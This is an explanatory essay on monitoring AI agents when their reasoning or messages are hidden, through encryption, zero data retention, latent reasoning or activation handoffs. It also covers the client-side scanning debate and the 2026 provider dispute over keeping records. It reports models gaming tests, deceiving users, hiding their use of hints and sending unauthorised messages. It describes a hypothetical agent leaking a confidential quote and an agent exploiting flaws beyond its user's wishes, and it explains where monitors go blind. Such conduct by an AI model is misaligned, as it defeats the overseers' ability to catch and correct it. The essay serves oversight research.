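# Overseeing AI agents whose messages or reasoning monitors cannot read

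## What monitors read, and how an agent's messages or reasoning can be hidden from them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and sending messages. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose task it is. Because an agent can do more in an hour than people there have time to check, companies leave much of the checking to monitors, which are programs, often AI models themselves, that examine an agent's activity and raise alerts. Monitors mostly read text: the agent's instructions, messages and commands and, when they have access to them, the notes the model writes while working out what to do.

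This kind of oversight is possible only if readable text exists and the overseer has access to it. Customers who want confidentiality deliberately keep text from outsiders, including the company that supplies the model. Engineers who want faster and cheaper models may eliminate the text altogether, often without meaning to hide anything. The two practices have little in common technically, but both leave a monitor with less to read.

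### How an agent works, step by step

A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent runs in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In its example, an agent files receipts from a business trip by transcribing each photo, picking out the amount and the vendor, and submitting the expense. If the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it lacks the cap figure and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

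A negotiation asks more of an overseer. Imagine a manufacturer whose purchasing agent has to buy 10,000 bearings from a supplier that also uses an agent. The manufacturer will pay up to $4.20 apiece for quick delivery. It has a slower rival's quote of $3.90 on file, which the agent may consult but must not disclose. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the mechanics of such a loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and they carry over to the bearings with little change:

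1. Ordinary software around the model (engineers call it the harness) assembles the prompt: the principal's instructions, a list of available tools and the history so far. A monitor reading the prompt learns what the agent is supposed to do, including the $4.20 ceiling and the ban on disclosing the quote.
2. The model reasons in writing. Here a monitor might find the thought that mentioning $3.90 would bring the supplier down, before the agent has mentioned anything.
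3. The model requests a tool call, such as sending a message or placing an order, and the harness carries it out. A monitor sees the exact action and, if it sits in the right place, can stop it.
4. The harness adds the result, perhaps the supplier's reply, to the prompt and queries the model again. A monitor sees what came in from outside, including any instructions that an outsider has planted there to mislead the agent.

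The loop ends when the model writes a message to its user instead of calling another tool. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before then. Codex sends the conversation so far with each query, so a prompt late in the run contains a fairly full record of it, unless the conversation has grown too long and the software has replaced it with a condensed version.

The writing in step 2 is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it puts into words before it answers or acts. It is for the model's use rather than the monitor's. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only so much in one pass of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input, much as a person does a long sum on paper.

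Because a model uses its chain of thought to work through a task, reading it can reveal a good deal about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought caught models subverting the tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) then used 13 evaluations across 24 test environments to compare monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict a model's relevant behaviour from the information it is given. In almost every setting, monitors with the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors with only the actions and final outputs.

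Part of the reason is that an action log records little beyond what happened. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that in a standard agent, wrong and missed tool calls are found only after execution, through logs or checks on the output. Missed calls are harder to detect. If the purchasing agent never looks up the supplier's delivery record, the log has no entry for the lookup, and someone has to notice that it is missing.

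### Text that exists, but out of the overseer's reach

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. With end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt the message. The company that carries it may learn when it was sent and how long it is, but cannot read it. If two agents talk over such a channel, their messages still exist in readable form at both endpoints, meaning the devices or accounts that send and receive them.

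When a user runs a model offline on their own machine, the developer receives neither the prompts nor the outputs, even if nothing is encrypted. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it this way. The machine's owner can still save all the prompts and outputs.

Business customers who use a model in the cloud can ask for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts or outputs once it has processed a request. This hides the content only partially. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems still evaluate each interaction, and OpenAI still retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law. Otherwise, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff cannot review it.

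The provider mainly loses the ability to look back at earlier interactions. OpenAI argues that some harmful intentions become clear only when several interactions are viewed together, such as when a user repeatedly probes the safeguards, several accounts coordinate, or an agent continues after being ordered to stop. A check that examines one interaction at a time may miss all of these. Codex reduces the problem somewhat because each request includes the earlier conversation, so a check could in principle review the current run, but not previous runs or those from other accounts.

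### No text to read

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing its input. The model converts them into text one word or piece of a word at a time. Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model does in its activations and never writes out in words.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, use the example of how long John, who writes 20 pages a day, will need to write three books of 400 pages each. A model that reasons in words writes that 3 × 400 = 1200, that 1200 / 20 = 60, and that the answer is 60. A latent-reasoning model writes only that the answer is 60, and so does a model that learned to answer without any intermediate reasoning. A monitor cannot tell those two apart from the output alone, but their scores differ. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model without reasoning got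 25.5 percent right, two latent-reasoning models got about 56 percent, and the model with written reasoning got 61.9 percent. These were small models, but the latent ones were evidently working something out between the question and the answer.

Agents can also pass activations to each other. Normally one agent writes a message and the next reads it from scratch, which loses any of the sender's internal state that the words don't express. *KVMARK* (2026) contrasts this with a latent handoff, in which the receiver takes over the sender's KV cache. This cache holds the numbers a model stores at every layer for each piece of text it has processed, which it uses as it continues. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, a receiver with that cache can resume as if it had processed the sender's context itself.

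The simplest form of communication without text requires both agents to have the same architecture. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (*Latent Cache Flow*, 2026) built a small adapter that translates between models. In early experiments, it was 8.5 times faster than communication through text. Rossi and colleagues write that agents today communicate in text, so this is still a research technique.

The extent to which commercial products use latent reasoning is disputed. Kahn (September 2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* that part of Astra used a looped design, which passes data through the same block of layers several times, so some of its reasoning never appeared in words. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. The company also disputed the original story, by the technology publication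 The Information, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, objected to the explanation because repeating layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought. Repeated layers add hidden computation before the next word, just as ordinary layers do. The model may need fewer written steps, but using a larger model would have the same effect.

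If more computation per word means fewer words of reasoning, monitors can end up with less to read even if nobody adopts an unusual design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It reports that models that were better at predicting text were also better at solving problems without a chain of thought, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. It is therefore better to think of a model as dividing its work between written and latent reasoning than to sort models into two kinds.

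### Problems that look similar

A readable chain of thought can still misstate why the model gave its answer. Ferreira and colleagues tested models by adding a user's guess to the question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". On commonsense questions, a correct guess raised the score of their model that writes out its reasoning from 62.9 to 86.4 percent. Earlier experiments of this type found that models often rely on such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. A monitor in that situation already has all the text, so giving it more access would not help.

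Providers also hide reasoning from users while keeping it readable for themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives users summaries instead of the raw chain of thought, and that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. In Codex, the user's machine receives a summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can decrypt. Since June 2026, Codex has also encrypted some of the instructions that a main agent passes to its subagents, so developers see an unreadable string instead of the task description. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* suggests that OpenAI may want to stop rivals from training on the text or avoid storing it in readable form, though OpenAI had given no reason.

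This is a real loss of oversight for the developer, though a monitor at OpenAI can still read the material. Under zero data retention, Bolin says, OpenAI keeps the customer's decryption key but not the data. The customer may have the encrypted reasoning on disk, so reading an old run would require both the customer's copy and OpenAI's key.

Monitors miss some text only because nobody thought to look for it. Agents can leave notes for one another in a shared file or on an unauthorised message board. An ordinary monitor can read such a channel once an overseer knows about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats "unintended agent-to-agent communication" as a separate topic.

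### What the overseer loses in the bearings negotiation

Suppose the purchasing agent plans to tell the supplier about the $3.90 quote, against its instructions. If a monitor can read all of the agent's reasoning and messages, it could catch the plan in the chain of thought and block the message before it is sent.

If the two agents use an end-to-end encrypted channel, the messaging company can no longer see the breach. The manufacturer still can, because its own agent is an endpoint. The AI provider can too if the model runs in its cloud, because the harness puts the supplier's replies and the agent's own messages into every new prompt, where the channel's encryption doesn't protect them.

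Under zero data retention, the provider's automated check might still catch the disclosure as it happens. But if the agent gives away one harmless-looking detail in each of twenty negotiations, the provider has no stored record that would reveal the pattern. If the manufacturer runs the model on its own server, the provider sees none of the negotiations. In each case, the manufacturer can keep a full transcript, which an auditor or a court could ask for.

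With latent reasoning, the manufacturer loses information too. The message to the supplier is still in plain words, so the overseer can see the breach but not the reasoning that led to it. The overseer gets no early warning and cannot tell whether the agent lost track of the ban or considered it and went ahead anyway. A failure that broke no rule would be even harder to find. If the agent settles at $4.15 when it could have had $4.00, the record shows a permissible price and no reasons.

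If the agents exchange activations, the manufacturer has no readable conversation either, only a purchase order and a block of numbers. It may also have disclosed more than any message would have, because a full KV cache carries the sender's context, which here includes the rival quote and the $4.20 ceiling. A court could order the manufacturer to hand over the numbers, but recovering a transcript from them would be a research problem.

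There are four main positions on how to respond. The first is to inspect text at the endpoint, where it is already readable. OpenAI plans to do this for zero-retention customers, using automated checks that report only an alert's category and severity. The nearest precedent is client-side scanning, the disputed practice of checking content on a user's own device and reporting matches to someone else. The second is to leave private text alone and inspect only actions, such as the order, the payment and the agent's requests for access. The third is to run the monitor inside trusted hardware, a part of a chip that would prevent even the machine's operator from reading the text and issue a signed report of the software loaded on it. The fourth is to keep reasoning in words. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) give the best-known statement of this position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.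 They warn that the ability to read a model's reasoning may be fragile and ask developers to consider this when deciding how to build their models.

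## The client-side scanning debate

Companies have long used software on their own servers to compare customers' uploads with a list of known images of child sexual abuse, and they report any matches. End-to-end encryption prevents this check, and client-side scanning is meant to restore it by moving the comparison to the user's phone or computer.

*Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports that police and intelligence agencies had lobbied for client-side scanning since 2018, but that Apple was the first to propose a concrete design. Apple announced the design in August 2021 and never deployed it, but the published details gave supporters and critics a specific system to debate.

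### Apple's design, from the photo to the report

The system in Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) would have scanned only photos about to be uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo library, so a phone with iCloud Photos turned off would have scanned nothing. Suppose iCloud Photos is turned on and the owner has just taken a holiday photo.

Under Apple's design, each phone would hold a list of hashes, which are short numbers computed from abuse images. Apple did not have the images. In the United States, the only non-governmental body that may legally keep them is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), so NCMEC and similar organisations elsewhere would send Apple the hashes. Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) says that Apple would discard any hash that had not come from at least two organisations under different governments. Apple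 would scramble the rest with a secret key and ship the same list to every user in the world inside the operating system. The phone's owner could not read the scrambled list, and Apple could read the hashes but had never seen the images behind them, so neither could tell from the list alone whether an entry really came from an abuse image.

Before uploading the holiday photo, the phone computes its hash. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Apple's NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, designed to stay the same when someone crops or resizes a picture or turns it black and white. It matches copies of listed images but doesn't identify what a picture shows, so it would miss a new abuse photo. The hash is still on the phone at this point, so nobody has learned anything from it.

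The blinded comparison comes next and uses a technique called private set intersection. Eric Rescorla of the browser maker Mozilla explains it in *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* (2021), on his blog Educated Guesswork (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). The photo's hash determines a position in the list, and the phone takes the scrambled entry there. The phone cannot tell whether that entry matches the photo, or even whether it is real, because Apple fills the empty positions with random numbers.

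A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how Apple can recognise a match when the phone can't. Say the listed image has hash h and Apple's secret key is the number a, so the entry on the phone is hᵃ. The holiday photo has hash p. The phone picks a random number r, locks a small package with the key (hᵃ)ʳ, and sends Apple the package and pʳ. Apple raises pʳ to the power a. If p equals h, the result is hᵃʳ, which is the key to the package. Otherwise the result doesn't open the package. The real protocol is more elaborate and uses a number system where nobody can feasibly recover a from hᵃ.

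Apple calls the package a safety voucher. It contains the photo's hash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy, under a second layer of encryption. The phone uploads a voucher with every photo, so the owner can't tell from the uploads which photos matched. Apple's server can remove the outer layer from the vouchers of matching photos, so it could count them. To prevent this, phones would mix in dummy vouchers whose outer layer always opens. Apple wrote that its servers would then learn nothing about a user's photos until there were enough matches. But Rescorla points out that the number of vouchers that open is an upper limit on the number of matches, and that Apple can estimate the true number if it knows how often phones insert dummies.

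The inner layer uses threshold secret sharing. Each phone has its own key for that layer and never sends the whole key, but each voucher from a matching photo carries one share of it. The shares are like points on a curve. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, but with one point too few, infinitely many curves still fit. Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30 matches, which it calculated would keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion per year. With enough shares, the server could open the matching vouchers, including any that arrived later, but no others.

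The server would then check the low-resolution copies with a second, different hash, and an Apple employee would look at them. Nobody at Apple would see a picture before this stage. If the pictures showed abuse, the employee would close the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The owner would find out when the account closed, and could appeal.

Apple didn't need to scan photos on the phone in 2021, because iCloud photos were not end-to-end encrypted and it could have scanned them on its servers. Rescorla found the choice puzzling and wondered whether Apple meant to encrypt the library later. But the design shows how little a scanner has to reveal to the company that runs it, if the phone runs the software as published and the list it checks photos against contains what it should.

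### The case for scanning

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) gives the fullest defence of the general idea. Ian Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. They wrote as encryption specialists who had also spent years working against child abuse, and stressed that the paper was not government policy.

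In their account, platforms that adopt end-to-end encryption are dismantling a protection that already works. NCMEC received 29.4 million reports in 2021. That number is misleading by itself, because many reports seem to result from people sharing an abuse video in disgust or as a misguided joke. The British figures are more informative. NCMEC sent 102,842 reports to the National Crime Agency, which passed 20,038 to local police, where they started or contributed to investigations. In the same year, over 6,500 people were arrested or voluntarily attended a police interview for child abuse offences, and the authorities safeguarded over 8,700 children.

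Levy and Robinson admit that they cannot trace individual convictions to individual reports. Some reports open a case, while others add evidence to one already under way. The reports also came from the existing system, in which platforms can mostly read what their users send, so they indicate what might be lost to encryption but not how much of it a scanner on the phone would recover.

Encryption leaves some information exposed, such as who contacts whom and when, but Levy and Robinson argue that inferences from it rarely give the police enough to act on. A new account that writes to many children and is mostly rejected may belong to a groomer or a spammer. Searches and arrests are highly intrusive, and an unexplained tip from an AI system that someone is probably doing something wrong would not justify them, so officers need the illegal content itself.

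Supporters also argue that a scanner can find targeted content without giving anyone access to everything else. Apple argued that its design was more private than scanning in the cloud, because the company would learn only about accounts with a collection of known abuse images. Child-safety bodies make a similar argument. The Internet Watch Foundation maintains the British list of such images. In November 2025 it argued that companies already check for known images in this way, and that the method works and respects users' privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary of the European debate by the anoni.net community.

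Image matching covers only part of the problem, though. Levy and Robinson sort online abuse into seven "harm archetypes", including teenagers who willingly exchange nude pictures, offenders who trade images, adults who groom children, and people who pay to direct abuse over a live stream. Each calls for different tools. To counter grooming, they suggest a language model that runs entirely on the child's phone. If a conversation seems to be turning dangerous, the software warns the child and encourages them to report it to a human moderator, but nothing leaves the phone unless the child sends it.

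### Searching people whom nobody suspects

*Bugs in our pockets* first appeared in October 2021, two months after Apple's announcement. Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of modern cryptography. They concluded that no design could substantially help the police without seriously endangering the privacy and security of law-abiding people.

Abelson and colleagues' most basic objection is that client-side scanning would search everyone instead of chosen targets. In the United States, investigators need a warrant to tap a phone, and the average wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. That expense is a safeguard because it forces them to choose their targets. A scanner on every phone makes it cheap to search everyone all the time. Abelson and colleagues apply principles that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2019, after discussions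 that included former senior officials of the FBI, CIA and NSA. One principle is that access to a phone should require proper legal authorisation in each case, such as a warrant. Scanning all phones by default violates that principle, however well the cryptography works.

Apple answered that its system would learn nothing about an innocent person's photos, and that anyone could avoid it by not using iCloud Photos. The two sides disagree about what makes something a search. If the harm is that another person sees your private things, a comparison whose results stay unreadable unless it finds thirty matches harms almost nobody. If the harm is that your things are inspected for someone else's purposes, under rules you cannot examine, the comparison is harmful even if nobody ever reads the results. Cryptography can determine who sees what, but it has no bearing on which view is right.

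The same objection applies to scanning on servers, which also covers everyone. But a server can check only what people upload to it, while software on the phone could also check a note that its owner never meant to send. Apple promised to scan only photos bound for iCloud. Abelson and colleagues reply that this limit was a matter of policy, and that a small change to the software would remove it. The grooming detector on the child's phone avoids much of this difficulty because the person whose messages it reads decides whether anyone else sees them.

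### New openings for attackers

A scanner also adds complicated software, which needs regular updates, to a device that people use for banking, medical matters and private conversation. The phone's owner then has to trust the organisations that compile the list, the people who supply them with images, and the staff who run the servers. An intruder or a corrupt employee at any of these points might be able to use the scanner for other purposes.

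China set a precedent in 2009, when the government required new computers to come with Green Dam, a program it advertised as a pornography filter. The program also searched for political and religious terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. It was so badly written that any website its users visited could take control of their computers.

Apple's scanner would have had much narrower access to the device, and Abelson and colleagues grant that a failure like Green Dam's was much less likely. But they see a dilemma over where to put a scanner. Offenders can evade a scanner in one messaging app by switching to another app. A scanner in the operating system is harder to evade, but anyone who hijacked it could copy everything on the phone and switch on the microphone.

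Someone could also use the scanner to get an innocent person into trouble, by sending them harmless-looking pictures that it mistakes for abuse. Levy and Robinson answer that several independent checks precede any referral to the police, and Apple's design included two of these, the second hash and the human reviewer. Such checks are a good answer to false accusations, but they don't help with bugs in the scanner or its update system, which an attacker could exploit without triggering a report. On that risk, Levy and Robinson say that poor designs could be catastrophic and that good ones are possible. The second claim has to be judged product by product, after outsiders have tried to break each one.

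### A list that nobody can inspect

The mathematics behind Apple's system for detecting child abuse images works for images of any kind. Rescorla points out that Apple could have used the same system to find everyone with a copy of a particular digital artwork by adding its hash to the list. Because possessing child abuse images is a crime, the public cannot check the list by inspecting the images behind the hashes. Abelson and colleagues fear that a government might secretly add photographs of protests, banned religious leaders or political rivals, and that phone owners would never know.

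Apple had foreseen this risk. It would use only hashes supplied by organisations in two countries and give all users the same list, so nobody could secretly target one person or one country's users with a special version. Apple would publish a fingerprint of each version, which users could compare with the one on their phone and auditors could check against the organisations' submissions. If the hash of a political photograph got onto the list anyway, the human reviewer would see that the photograph was not abuse and would not report it. Apple also promised to refuse any government's request to add other material.

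Levy and Robinson likewise consider the problem fairly easy to fix technically. Child-protection organisations would agree on one consistent list, with cryptographic evidence of its contents. The organisations could vouch for this evidence publicly, and auditors could examine it in private. Levy and Robinson expect the legal and political side to be harder. A separate technical literature covers whether outsiders can really verify a secret list.

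These measures protect much better against a secret change than against an open one. To add a photograph covertly, conspirators would need to corrupt two organisations and then Apple's reviewers. A government that passes a law doesn't need to corrupt anyone, and only Apple's willingness to refuse could stop it. Abelson and colleagues recall that Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. They also ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus jointly submitted a list, which would formally satisfy the two-country rule.

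This danger is usually called scope creep, the extension of a monitoring system to targets it was not introduced for. Scope creep can happen without deceit, since a tool that already runs on a billion phones will look useful for other purposes. Abelson and colleagues expect that courts would first order companies to block intimate pictures published without consent, which many people would welcome, and that copyright owners would then ask for blocking too.

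### Opponents who adapt

People who trade abuse images will try to defeat a scanner, and moving it to the phone makes this easier because they can take the software apart. A company can keep its methods secret on a server, use as much computing power as it likes and compare activity across millions of accounts, but it cannot fully do any of these things on a phone.

Outsiders took about two weeks to extract an early version of NeuralHash that was already present in iPhones. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had made harmless images whose hashes matched those of unrelated pictures. Abelson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which nearly invisible changes hid 99.9 percent of the images from detection.

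Apple planned to defend against colliding images with the threshold, a second hash kept secret on its servers, and human review. These defences stop a harmless picture from being reported to the police, although a flood of such pictures could still waste the reviewers' time. They do not stop an illegal picture from going undetected.

Levy and Robinson explain when this objection applies. Offenders who send each other images may well install altered apps that don't report honestly. The weakness is real in that case, although some measures would make it harder to exploit. But a child who is being groomed has no reason to disable software that protects them, and the groomer, who is trying to deceive the child, gains nothing from a harmless image that the scanner mistakes for abuse. A scanner is therefore much more robust when the person holding the device wants it to work. Apple's scanner was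 meant to catch that person, so it depended on Apple's control over which software iPhones can run.

### What happened to the plan and to the laws

In September 2021 Apple postponed the launch, citing feedback from customers, researchers and advocacy groups. In December 2022 it abandoned the plan and announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. In August 2023 it explained its reasons more fully in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted the plan revived. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would create new openings for data thieves. He added that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search other encrypted systems.

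Apple had thus adopted two of its critics' main objections, two years after arguing that its safeguards answered them. This doesn't prove that the safeguards would have failed, since they were never used. But it gives some reason to doubt the promise to refuse governments' requests, because Apple itself no longer wanted to depend on it.

Apple kept another feature from the same announcement, in which software on a child's phone blurs nude pictures in messages and warns the child before they open or send one. In the 2021 version, parents of a child under 13 could also receive an alert if the child went ahead. Apple received no information from the warnings or the alerts.

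Meanwhile, lawmakers were considering whether to make detection compulsory. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse content in private messages as well as public posts. Ofcom must first obtain an expert's report and decide that the order is necessary and proportionate. The Act does not mention client-side scanning, but an end-to-end encrypted service has few other ways to comply. After messaging companies protested, the government told Parliament in September 2023 that Ofcom could issue such an order only where it was technically feasible, but the power remained in the Act.

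The European Union's debate has lasted longer. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation, which opponents call "Chat Control", that would require services to detect abuse material when ordered to. The Commission praised end-to-end encryption in the text and prescribed no detection technique, but Abelson and colleagues concluded that an encrypted service could comply only by scanning on the device or giving up its encryption. The European Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages in 2023, and the member states eventually did too (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The member states' negotiating position of November 2025 no longer required companies to scan all private messages, but opponents quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) objected that it would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

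Voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages needs a special exemption from EU privacy rules. The exemption lapsed in April 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *EU einig bei «Chatkontrolle»* (2026), and the EU restored it in July. It now runs until 3 April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications.

At the start of December 2026, the permanent regulation was still under negotiation, and a meeting on 8 December was supposed to conclude the talks. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* reports that the negotiators had provisionally left out encrypted content, which should also exclude client-side scanning. They still disagreed about unencrypted messages. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to allow searches only for known images, only among specific users, and only with a judge's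 prior approval. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the negotiators still hadn't agreed on important points on 2 December.

Opponents and supporters of scanning both campaigned to the end. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), an opponent's account. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation warned the Irish government, which was chairing the talks for the member states, that children's safety was at risk unless they reached agreement "without delay".

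The European talks offer some evidence both for and against scope creep. The nine governments' demands go well beyond what Apple proposed, because finding new images or grooming requires judging content instead of matching it against a list. But the governments made those demands openly, in a negotiation where Parliament could resist, and the most intrusive part of the original European proposal is gone for now.

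### The arguments, stated for use on other systems

The dispute was about phones and pictures, but little in the reasoning depends on either, so the arguments below are stated in general terms. The first two favour scanning, the next five oppose it, and the last is about when it works best.

1. Hiding the content ends a check that was catching serious harm, and the information that stays visible cannot replace it.
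2. A check at the endpoint can report forbidden material and reveal nothing else to whoever runs it.
3. The check searches everyone, including people whom nobody has reason to suspect, in a place they could expect to be private.
4. The checking software, its updates and the people who control it give attackers new ways in.
5. Whoever controls the list of targets can change it without the knowledge of the people it is used on.
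6. Once the check is in place, governments or companies will openly extend it to other targets.
7. People who want to defeat the check can study it, and then either slip past it or swamp it with false alarms.
8. The check is more reliable, and easier to justify, when it protects the person whose device it runs on.

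## The case for monitoring where the readable text is held

When an AI provider is not allowed to keep its customers' text, another party usually has it too. In the bearings negotiation, the manufacturer holds the full transcript and may read it, since the agent works for the manufacturer. People who favour monitoring at the endpoint conclude that monitors should run wherever readable records remain, and should reveal as little as possible to outsiders about what they find.

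Monitors need to read the text where it is held because reading each request once, as the model processes it, can miss misuse made up of steps that look harmless one at a time. Providers already do the one-time reading for zero-retention customers. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what it can miss (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access and which security tools can detect it. A student or a system administrator might ask either question, but together they look like preparation for a break-in.

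Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds the case of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that when a thief uses a company's stolen passwords or keys, each request looks ordinary by itself. Only a change from the company's normal pattern reveals the theft.

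Monitoring across sessions is more valuable with agents because they carry work from one session to the next. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation that Anthropic had documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Sometimes no human is doing wrong, and the agent has gone beyond what its user wanted, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

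A monitor cannot detect behaviour over time unless some information is retained, as Sanchit Vir Gogia of the advisory firm Greyhound Research points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. In 2026 the two leading American AI companies disagreed for about ten weeks over who should keep that information.

### The dispute over who keeps the records

Anthropic first responded by keeping the records itself. From 9 June 2026, it retained all prompts to and outputs from its most capable models, initially Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Organisations with zero data retention had to give it up wherever they wanted to use the new models.

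Anthropic limited its own access to the conversations it retained. By default, no employee could read them. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a critical article from early September.

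Many customers accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another vendor hold sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. Rules also govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Regulated firms have staff cleared for that work, but Anthropic's reviewers did not have that clearance. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

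In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors did not follow. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would instead keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI gave the same reason as Anthropic for wanting to look across interactions, but argued that compulsory retention by the provider conflicted with many organisations' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve. The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

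Within a day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff wrote in an X post quoted by The Stack that his company was preparing something similar. Customers would own and control the infrastructure that held the data, and Anthropic would supply the automated monitoring. He said the two companies had reached the same conclusion and the same solution.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers, including eight members of a banking-security group. Those eight specified who should hold the data and the keys, what the automated review could see, and when a person could look. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still applies the 30-day rule by default to each new model in the class, including Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Customers who join the new scheme keep the records in their own cloud accounts.

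In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. This was somewhat inconsistent with its argument that retention was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. The exemption makes sense if Anthropic thought that established companies posed less risk than unknown ones, or that the risk was tolerable for a few months. It kept the right to withdraw the exemption if anyone misused it.

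Both systems have now reached customers. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI now refers customers to an appendix of the technical white paper it had promised for September, so that paper has been published. Anthropic's system was in public beta by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). It works for customers who buy Claude from Anthropic, Amazon or Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry platform is still to come.

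### One flagged session under each system

Suppose a thief has stolen the manufacturer's API key, the secret code that lets its software log in to the model, and uses it for the two conversations in Houze's example.

Under Private Safety Processing, an automated check reads each of the thief's requests as it comes in. According to Convective, which draws on OpenAI's implementation guide, if the check refers a request for further attention or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the manufacturer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the manufacturer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where the record is stored, but no copy. If the manufacturer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its key alone.

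OpenAI's software then examines related records together and, if it works, connects the two conversations. The manufacturer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. Its employees are still not allowed to open the conversations. The manufacturer's security staff look up the records, find that nobody in the company wrote the prompts, and replace the key. If OpenAI has already restricted the account, the staff can appeal by showing OpenAI the relevant material.

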